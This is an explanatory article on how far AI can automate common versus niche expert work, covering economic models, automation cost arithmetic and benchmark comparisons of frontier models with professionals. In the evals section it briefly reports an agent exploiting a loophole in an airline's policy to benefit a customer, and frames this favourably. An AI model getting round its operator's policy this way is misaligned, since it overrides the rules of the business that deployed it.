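# AI automation of routine and expert work: how frontier models compare with human experts

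## What common work and expert work mean

Automation means using machines to do tasks that people used to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of tasks that can be automated, because a general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, write a program or answer a medical question without being built specifically for any of them. The leading models pass licensing exams in law and medicine. Some economists and AI researchers think AI mainly makes frequent, well-defined tasks cheap and leaves the difficult remainder to people, while others think it also takes over rare, expert work, which depends on judgement and on knowing a particular client or patient. Much of the evidence comes from comparing frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, with human professionals on the same work.

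Comparisons of AI models with human experts nearly always concern tasks, not jobs. A task is one piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as a report on one X-ray, and a job is made up of many tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and keeps up with research. Software that reads X-rays perfectly takes over one of those tasks, and the effect on the job depends on the others.

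### Three meanings of "common"

In this debate, "common" can mean that a task recurs often in nearly the same form. It can also mean that the task is routine, in the sense that someone can write its steps down as rules, or that it is easy. Running a monthly payroll fits all three meanings, or nearly so, which may be why people switch between them without noticing.

Other tasks are common in one sense but not in another. Radiologists in screening programmes read mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) as often as other workers process payroll, and a large Swedish trial has already tested AI support for the task. But no rulebook captures which faint shadows matter, and reading the images takes years of medical training. A tax plan for a family firm whose founder wants to retire is made only once and also takes long training, but part of the work follows written rules because the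 tax code is public. Sorting a particular box of odd photographs from the attic also happens only once, and nobody could write a procedure for it, yet most adults could do it in an afternoon.

| Task | Does it recur? | Can someone write the steps as rules? | How much expertise does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payroll | Constantly | Almost entirely | Modest |
| Reading a screening mammogram | Constantly | No | Years of training |
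| Tax plan for one family firm | Once | In part | Years of training |
| Sorting a box of odd photographs | Once | No | None |

A common task comes up often in nearly the same form, regardless of the skill it requires. A niche task comes up rarely or differs each time. An expert task is one that only people with long training or experience can do acceptably.

### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

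Economists were studying which tasks machines can do long before language models existed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Computers in 2003 worked on the same principle, since a programmer had to specify in advance what the machine should do in every situation.

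So they expected computers to replace people in record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, and to make people more productive at non-routine work such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others. US data for 1960 to 1998 fitted this prediction. On a scale where 50 is the average job in 1960, the routine cognitive content of American work fell from 51.8 to 44.4 between 1980 and 1998, while the non-routine analytic content rose from 53.2 to 58.7.

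Whether a task is routine in this sense has little to do with how easy it is. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque both counted as non-routine in 2003, although most adults do them without much thought. Autor and colleagues explained this with an idea from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, such as how to drive well, is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words, so programmers cannot write code for it.

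People disagree about why experts can't put everything they know into words. The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the physics of riding a bicycle can in principle be fully explained, but that riders can't compute fast enough to use the rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no number of if–then rules could capture what an expert knows, because rules come in discrete steps, while the variables an expert weighs vary continuously and affect one another. That doesn't seem to follow, since enough small steps can approximate a smooth curve as closely as anyone likes. The question is then, as it was for Collins, how much computation the rules would take. In practice, engineers spent decades trying to write experts' knowledge down as rules, in programs called expert systems, and failed to capture much of it.

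Current AI models avoid this obstacle by learning from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. A diagnostic model that learns from raw data can discover a relevant variable that a program limited to ten chosen variables would miss. Autor and Thompson conclude that AI has "arguably overcome" Polanyi's paradox, but that the machines can almost never explain to people what they have learned. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), however, models inferred experts' tacit knowledge from the experts' behaviour and put it into words. The resulting text improved decisions and narrowed the gap between novices' and experts' scores more effectively than the experts' own explanations did.

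If this is right, the lack of explicit rules no longer prevents machines from doing diagnosis or legal writing. A shortage of examples still might, and the number of examples depends on how often a task recurs.

### Expertise is a separate matter

The lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Roughly speaking, both keep people from colliding with vehicles. Most adults could do the guard's work right away. The guard's median pay is $36,370 a year, and the controller's is $137,380.

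Routine tasks can be the hardest part of a job or the easiest. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows this with two kinds of clerk who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified for the job. From 1980 to 2018, their number in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking, so more people could do the work. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Pay and employment also moved in opposite directions across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting case, that computers let fewer clerks do all the accounting anyone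 wanted.

### Written and unwritten context

Context means the facts about a client, firm or case that a task depends on. Much of it is written down in accounts, contracts and emails, and a model can use it if someone supplies it and it fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. The rest is in people's heads. Autor and Thompson give the example of filing a travel expense claim, which takes no special skill but which a professional cannot fully delegate, because only she knows why she spent the money.

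This obstacle differs from tacit knowledge because the traveller could state her reason in one sentence, but it isn't written anywhere. In the family firm, the accounts and deeds are on paper, but the founder's distrust of his son-in-law probably isn't. A model may have learned a tax adviser's skill from examples and still produce a useless plan because it lacks that fact.

### How researchers compare models with people

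A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it returns an answer and stops. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using files, software and the web. An agent's scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, time and instructions.

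Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic reports that scaffold design substantially affects long coding work, and it settled on three agents, one to plan, one to build and one to evaluate. A poor score can therefore reflect a poor scaffold around a capable model.

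A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare models. Anthropic advises using tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. This is sound advice for measurement, but it tilts benchmarks towards work with agreed answers, and experts in law or medicine often disagree on the hard cases. Fixed criteria can also penalise good work. The model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

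When a task has many possible good answers, judges score the work against a rubric, a list of requirements. Anthropic's sample rubric for an agent that handles a refund requires the agent to show empathy with a frustrated customer, explain the resolution clearly and base its reply on the company's policy. A separate check determines whether the refund went through. The judge may be a person or another AI model. An AI judge is cheaper but needs regular checking against human experts.

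Models also do better on some runs than on others. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, independently on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding on all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, which matters to a customer who relies on it every time. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, which matters to someone who can recognise a good attempt.

The expert baseline is the result that human professionals get on the same tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI model for writing code, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt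 became the baseline, a higher bar than the typical expert's attempt.

Few comparisons are that careful. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, call for stricter and better documented baselines across the field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators to state the number of participants, their field of expertise, and their education or experience. Small samples give noisy baselines, and a claim that a model is "better than experts" means little unless readers know who the experts were.

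### The two rival claims

The narrow claim, that AI mainly makes common work cheaper, is strongest when its defenders accept that AI can do difficult things. They can grant that a model reads mammograms as well as a radiologist, since hospitals hold large archives of past scans with known outcomes. They stress repetition because a common task leaves many examples to learn from and repays the cost of setting up a system and checking its output. The tax plan for the family firm leaves almost no examples and depends on facts that nobody has written down, and its mistakes may not appear for years.

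Defenders of the wide claim, that AI also takes over niche expert work, reply that hardly any task is made up entirely of new parts. Nobody has drawn up this plan before, but it involves inheritance rules, company valuations and family quarrels, which all appear often in the text used to train models. A model with general skill therefore does not need to have seen many copies of the case. An agent can find the missing facts by reading the firm's files and questioning the founder, as a newly hired adviser would.

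Success on mammograms is thus no evidence for either side, because both expect it. Success or failure on the tax plan is.

| | Narrow claim | Wide claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks models should pass | Common tasks, expert ones included; scores should drop on niche tasks and wherever context is unwritten | Niche expert tasks as well, with any gap to professionals closing as models improve |
| Who should gain from using AI | Experienced people, who hand off supporting work and catch the errors | Novices first, because the model supplies expertise they lack; later, human help adds little |
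| Which jobs should change first | Jobs that consist mostly of common tasks, such as clerical work and customer service | Highly paid professions too, including medicine and law |

The prediction about human help has a precedent in chess and Go, where teams of a person and a machine briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved and a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson expect that AI diagnosis may lower doctors' pay and, if regulators allow it, let nurse practitioners do work that the rules now often reserve for physicians. They expect senior software engineers' pay to rise, because AI takes over boilerplate code and leaves the design work.

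Junior engineers are hard to classify because basic programming is a supporting task for senior engineers but the expertise for which firms hire juniors. Autor and Thompson predict lower entry-level wages, perhaps with more people entering the field. A fall in junior pay would not show whether the narrow or the wide claim is right, because the automated work could be called common under the first and expert under the second.

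## Economic theory: which tasks are worth automating

Whether a task is worth automating depends partly on cost. A machine can do a task well and still cost more than the person it would replace. Which is cheaper often depends on how frequently the task recurs.

### A break-even condition

Suppose a person can do a task at cost H, and the task comes up N times. Doing it by hand costs N × H. A firm that automates the task first pays a set-up cost F for writing software, collecting data and testing. It then pays four costs each time the task comes up: r to run the machine, b to give it the facts of the case and say what is wanted, v for a person to review the result, and E, the expected cost of failure. E is the chance of an unusable result multiplied by what such a result costs. If the reviewer catches every failure and someone then does the task by hand, a failure costs H, so a 20% failure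 rate adds 0.2 × H to each task.

Automation is cheaper when F + N × (r + b + v + E) is less than N × H. Rearranging gives:

N × (H − r − b − v − E) > F

The term in brackets is the saving per task. If it is positive, the firm breaks even once the number of tasks reaches F divided by the saving. If it is zero or negative, the firm never breaks even, however often it repeats the task.

Suppose a company buys custom software for $200,000, and the software saves $50 each time someone uses it. The company needs 4,000 uses to recover the cost, which would take 200 working days at 20 uses a day but 200 years at 20 uses a year.

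Now suppose the company uses a general model instead, on a task that costs $60 by hand. Someone spends $155 worth of time writing standing instructions, so nobody has to brief the model each time. Each use then saves $31, and the company recovers the $155 after five uses.

The last hypothetical example is an expert task that comes up once. An expert paid $150 an hour takes eight hours to do it by hand. With a model, the expert spends two hours briefing it and two hours reviewing its work, and redoes the whole task if the model fails.

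| Invented figures | $60 task, general model | One-off expert task, 50% failures | One-off expert task, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost by hand | $60 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Running | $2 | $20 | $20 |
| Briefing | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Review | $15 | $300 | $300 |
| Expected cost of redoing | $12 | $600 | $240 |
| Saving per task | $31 | −$20 | $340 |

The expert breaks even at a failure rate of about 48%. This holds even if the task never comes up again, because the developer of the general model has already paid most of the set-up cost and spreads it over all its customers. With general models, set-up cost therefore no longer prevents niche tasks from being automated. The remaining obstacles are briefing, review and reliability, which matter most where the context is unwritten or where only an expert can tell good work from bad.

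The figures also overstate the saving from automation, because they assume that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten at the 20% failure rate, and each missed mistake costs the client $20,000, the expected cost rises by $400, which eliminates the saving. The family firm's tax plan carries this risk.

### Computer vision, one firm at a time

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates real costs for computer vision, software that interprets images. It calls the break-even point the minimum viable scale. In one example, a bakery has five bakers earning $48,000 a year each. Checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of their duties, so a camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The paper estimates that a production-ready system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer, plus $242,840 a year to maintain.

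"Beyond AI Exposure" (Svanberg et al., 2024) covers 414 visual tasks in US non-farm businesses, drawn from O*NET, a government database of what each occupation does. People familiar with the tasks were asked how accurate a replacement would have to be. The paper then compares the estimated cost of building each system with the pay it would save over five years. The system had to match a competent worker, so software that merely helps the worker did not count. On these assumptions, firms would want to automate tasks that account for 23% of the pay for visual work. That is about 0.4% of all pay in those businesses, since visual work makes up only 1.6%.

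The result depends mainly on scale. The median employee works in a firm that could profitably automate almost none of its visual tasks, and even a company the size of Walmart could profitably automate less than 15% of them. The 23% would rise to 49% with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and to 88% if a single system served the whole US economy.

Some of the inputs are weak. The engineering cost comes from a single case study of a time-series forecasting project, which did not involve images. For around 40% of the tasks, the required accuracy was beyond the range of the data, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate. However, when they varied their cost assumptions one at a time, the share worth automating never rose above 33%. Their measures accounted for 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020, slightly more than the 10.7% for the best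 of eight older measures of exposure to technology.

A more serious objection is that firms may be able to use a general model without building anything. Svanberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two reasons to doubt it. The first is that general models lack private data. One manufacturer, for example, wanted software to recognise its own spare parts in customers' photographs, and no outside developer would have seen enough of those parts. The second is that they expected progress in general models to slow as training costs rose.

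The second reason has not held up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was still rising in October 2026 with no sign of slowing. The first reason is weaker than it was, because the manufacturer can now put its parts catalogue into the model's context window instead of training a system on it. This replaces the cost of training with the cost of briefing the model, but it helps only if the model reads the catalogue reliably. Svanberg and colleagues thought that language skills carry over from one setting to another better than vision does.

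*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier study, models firms that can automate part of a task rather than all or none of it. Each firm chooses how accurate its system should be. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. Greater accuracy saves workers time by leaving them less uncertainty to resolve. The firm stops improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the time it saves, and a person does the rest of the work. Using a survey of 3,778 people who know the tasks, the researchers estimated that firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual work, mostly by automating parts of tasks.

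Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often a lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their own figures for shared systems seem to conflict with this, since when one service supplies every firm that does a task, the firms that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the task. Developers sell general models this way, so the conclusion is strongest for firms that build their own systems and doubtful for other firms. It may still hold for tasks with many varied parts and much tacit knowledge, which Li and colleagues expect to remain unattractive to automate.

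### The falling price of AI performance

Running costs are the one item in the formula that researchers can track closely over time, and they are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

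The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter when the score is first reached and by 32% a quarter two years later. Epoch AI's older *LLM inference price trends* estimated a yearly fall of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen, and the new average is near the bottom of that range. These figures measure prices, not costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may be a subsidy.

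Tasks that AI has only recently become able to do stay expensive for a while. These harder tasks often need many more steps, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the customer pays for those steps on every run. Training cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows, but the cost of each run falls only as the price of a given level of capability falls, which happens fast.

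Lower running costs do little for the one-off expert task. A 13-fold price cut takes the running cost from $20 to about $1.50, but at a 50% failure rate the expert still loses $1.50. Halving the briefing time would be worth $150. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article made the same point about real projects, where the total cost includes retries, checking and a person who signs off, and guessed that this total falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

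However, when model runs are cheap, repeating them can improve reliability. Suppose the expert has the model attempt the task ten times, for $200 in total, and has other models choose the best attempt. If that cuts the failure rate from 50% to 20%, the $20 loss becomes a saving of $160. This depends on the other models recognising a good attempt, which they may not be able to do for some kinds of work.

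### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu bases his forecast of AI's economic effects partly on how hard tasks are for AI to learn. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing and treating a persistent cough, have no such measure, and the right action depends on many features of the situation. He argues that a model can learn these tasks only by imitating people, so it will struggle to outperform them.

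Whether a task has a reliable measure of success is a separate question from whether it is common or requires expertise. Reading mammograms is expert work, but it has a reliable measure of success. Tax planning for a family firm lacks one, because nobody finds out how the firm would have done under a different plan.

Acemoglu forecasts AI's effect on productivity across the US economy over ten years by multiplying three numbers. AI could affect about 20% of US work. He assumes firms will find 23% of that work worth automating within the decade, a share he takes from Svanberg and colleagues, which leaves 4.6% of all work. The average cost saving on that 4.6% is about 14%, so productivity rises by roughly 0.7%. He then lowers the forecast to a little over 0.5% because the saving comes from early experiments on easy-to-learn tasks.

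The 23% is the most doubtful input, because it applies only if each firm builds its own system for each task. With the 88% that Svanberg and colleagues found for a shared system, the same multiplication gives about 2.5%. That is still not a boom, and the 23% and 88% both come from vision tasks, which may be a poor guide to language tasks. But because changing this one input more than triples the forecast, the forecast can't settle how far automation will reach.

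The claim about learning is harder to dismiss, but other economists start from a rival assumption. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes that tasks differ only in how much computation they need, and that at any date machines can do every task below some threshold. How hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Vision, for example, feels effortless but uses much of the brain. In this model, a task can be automated even if it has no measure of success, so the tax plan stays with people only until the threshold rises past the computation it needs.

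The two assumptions imply different results for work that people can judge but not measure, such as legal drafting. If Acemoglu is right, models' scores on such work should lag well behind their scores in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, and should level off near the standard of the people the models imitate. If computation is the obstacle, scores on such work should keep rising past that level.

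*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) takes a position between these two. In its model, data makes machines better at tasks they already do and also brings new tasks within reach. Depending on the conditions, the economy ends up partly or fully automated. Even when it is heading for full automation, each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the one before. A long tail of niche work could therefore survive for decades even if the wide claim is eventually true.

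### Jobs in which one weak step spoils the result

The analysis so far treats tasks separately, but in many jobs one bad step spoils the whole. The economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI. In its model, a worker's output is the product of the qualities of their tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time the worker spends on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality and frees the time the worker would have spent on it.

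Suppose a worker has four hours to divide among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. With one hour on each task, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does two of the tasks at a quality of 0.7, the worker can spend two hours on each of the others, and output is 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 × 2 = 1.96. Output nearly doubles even though the machine does both of its tasks worse than the worker did. At a machine quality of 0.4, output would fall to 0.64.

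Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They therefore think that the usual exposure scores, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate how many people will lose their jobs. Firms may also automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly.

The most important assumption is that spending twice as long on a task doubles its quality. A tax adviser who listens to a founder for four hours instead of two probably learns more, but not twice as much. Automation adds little when extra time barely improves quality.

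Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs either. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and customers buy far more, the firm may hire.

Imas also argues that jobs made up of many tasks are safer. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If it is a worker's only remaining task, automating it saves the firm the whole wage. If 19 others remain, the firm still needs the worker, so it has less reason to pay the $10 million. He therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who analyse data, make slides and talk to clients, among other tasks.

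A reader of Imas's article concluded from this that firms will wait to automate a job until other developments have automated all but its last task. The job would then disappear almost overnight, after years in which its workers became more and more valuable. General models make this more plausible. The $10 million is the set-up cost for one task, but a firm that subscribes to a general model for the slides also gets the data analysis.

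Whether a task is worth automating also depends on the effort of handing work back and forth between people and AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) split jobs into steps and let AI do several consecutive steps before a person checks the result. The person then briefs and reviews once per chain instead of once per step. It can therefore be worth giving AI a step that a person does better, if that step is in the middle of a chain. Their data fit this. The steps that AI does cluster together, and people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered.

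Longer chains fail more often because the difficulties of the steps add up. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. In the break-even formula, chaining lowers b and v and raises E. Better reliability therefore both reduces failures and allows longer chains.

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link idea to the entire economy. In their model, as Princeton (2026) summarised it, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%, because everything else would still take as long as before. In the same model, income becomes infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do all tasks, but growth slows if people always do some of them. The 2% estimate is based on a fixed set of software tasks, whereas the broader claim about AI automation is that this set will grow.

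### Losing the simple tasks or the expert ones

In the O-ring example, it didn't matter which two of the four tasks were automated, but in Autor and Thompson's account it does. Their explanation of the accounting and inventory clerks rests on two assumptions. The first is that expertise runs along a single scale, so someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. The second is that the tasks in an occupation are bundled, so whoever holds the job must be able to do everything the machine doesn't.

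The hardest task left after automation therefore determines who qualifies for the job, and so what it pays. Slides for an MIT (2026) course apply this to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whichever tasks are automated. Automating the expert tasks raises employment but leaves pay flat or lower, while automating the simple ones raises pay but leaves employment flat or lower.

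To test this, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by vocabulary, so that the results wouldn't depend on their own opinion of each job. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and is used mostly in one field. They scored job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 this way and identified which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew, much as they would if demand for their work had risen.

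Their results count against a simple reading of the O-ring model, in which automation raises workers' pay by giving them more time for their remaining tasks. Computers gave inventory clerks more time for counting and stocking, but their pay fell. This doesn't refute Gans and Goldfarb, who say only that income can rise, but the O-ring argument needs a further condition, that few people can do the remaining tasks.

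The weakest assumption in Autor and Thompson's account is that each job is a fixed bundle of tasks. This is reasonable for computers between 1977 and 2018, when job titles mostly stayed the same. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the firm decides which tasks go into which job, and each added task raises the pay it must offer for all the worker's time. If a machine takes over an expert's hard tasks, such a firm has a reason to give the remaining simple ones to a lower-paid worker. The expert might then lose the job instead of keeping it at lower pay.

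Ranking people on a single scale is also a simplification. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who differ in their skill at each task and choose what to delegate. In many of its cases, better automation first narrows the gaps between workers and later widens them. An experiment with an early AI model could therefore show novices catching up, while the same experiment with a later one could show them falling further behind. In Althoff and Reichardt's (2026) model, AI reduces inequality, but the least skilled workers face the highest adoption costs, which limits the reduction.

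The effect on the tax adviser's pay depends largely on which tasks remain after a model has done the valuations and the inheritance law. If the remaining work is getting the founder to admit that he distrusts his son-in-law, and few people can do that, the adviser's pay should rise. If a tactful person with no tax training could do it, the adviser's pay should fall, as it did for inventory clerks.

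## GDPval: professional documents judged blind against experts' work

Whether a model could take over the valuations in the family firm's tax plan depends on how good its work is. Economic theory can't settle that, but benchmark scores can help. If Acemoglu is right that models learn such work only by imitating people, their scores should level off near those people's standard. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, can be used to check this for office work. Professionals compare a model's report, spreadsheet or slides with an expert's version without knowing which is which.

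### How OpenAI built the benchmark

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and shipping clerks, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI chose them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it considered only occupations that do at least 60% of their work on a computer and picked up to five with the highest total pay.

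Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own past work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants passed the selection. Each task consists of a request, any files it needs and a finished piece of work, which serves as the expert baseline. At least three reviewers, and on average five, checked each task. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, 220 in all. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure. The median public task takes five hours and is worth about $175 at the occupation's median wage.

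Experts in each occupation also rated how typical the tasks are, and the public tasks averaged 4.5 out of 5. Most are therefore probably common tasks, though many need an expert. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Good results on GDPval would therefore be evidence that AI can do more than routine work, but weaker evidence that it can handle niche tasks or work that depends on unwritten context.

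### One task, from request to verdict

In one public task, an audio and video technician for a touring band must draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue's crew where to put the musicians, microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers. The full request is on *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The band has five members. The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces but also want their voices in the floor speakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, but wears no earpiece and needs a floor speaker at about ten o'clock. The bass player doesn't sing but wants a microphone for banter, and also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each with its own connection box. The stage plot must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. It needs icons for the equipment and numbered lists of inputs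 and outputs, with the floor speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

Some of this takes trade knowledge. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, so on this plot it is on the left of the page. A technician who got that wrong would put the whole band on the wrong side. But the request also states things a technician would normally learn from working with the band, such as that the singers want both earpieces and floor speakers.

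OpenAI gives another professional from the same occupation the request, any files that came with it and two unlabelled plots, one by the model and one by the expert who wrote the task. The grader picks the better one or calls a tie. These blind pairwise comparisons took over an hour each on average in the first round. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, which makes nine verdicts per task. If the model's plots win four times, tie twice and lose three times, its win-or-tie rate on this task is six out of nine, or 67%. The headline score averages this rate over the 220 public tasks.

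### Scores since September 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate of the seven models in the first round, at 47.6%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), listed GPT-5.2 Pro as the top model in February 2026, at 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then reported scores above 80% for two newer OpenAI models and one from Anthropic.

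| Model | Published | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.5, 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With GPT-5.5, 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | With GPT-5.5, 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | With GPT-5.5, 2026 | 84.9% |

Ties count in a model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would have a win-or-tie rate a little over 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, its rate would be 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the expert's.

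The scores seem to count against Acemoglu's view because they rose well past the experts' level instead of stopping near it. A reasonable reply is that a model that has learned from thousands of professionals may beat any one of them without surpassing the best, and each task's baseline is a single expert's work. *TasteVal* set a harder standard by using the best of several human attempts. Brand and Burnham add that they don't know how OpenAI paid the task writers, who may have had little incentive to make the tasks realistic. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the experts were well paid.

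OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists results on dozens of other benchmarks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) found the omission odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. One likely reason for the omission is that the best models score so close to GDPval's maximum that their scores hardly differ. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version.

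GDPval is also the easiest of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed. The top scores in February 2026 were 30% on APEX-Agents, which imitates a cluttered office computer, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects.

### GDPval-AA ranks models against one another

Newer models appear in GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' own ranking, which uses the 220 public tasks and gives every model the same scaffold. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an AI judge sees two models' attempts at the same task and picks the better one, without comparing either with an expert's work. The company draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

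Each model gets an Elo rating based on these verdicts, as chess players do from their games. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is unreliable.

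Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Based on its rating, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time, but the rating would be the same whether both models were far better or far worse than human experts.

An earlier version, from June 2026, included the experts' own work and set its rating at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A model rated above that had produced work that the AI judge tended to prefer to the experts'. This is closer to what GDPval measures, but because the judge was an AI model, the rating measures only what AI models prefer.

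A model's ranking also depends on how long it works. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models, so it may be the stronger model but rank lower because it stops sooner. Similarly, in OpenAI's original tests, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5's results by up to 6.1 percentage points.

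### Where models won and lost

In the first round, the strongest models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly. Results also varied widely between occupations, but each occupation has only five public tasks, so a single task accounts for 20% of its score. The results are therefore weak evidence about any one occupation.

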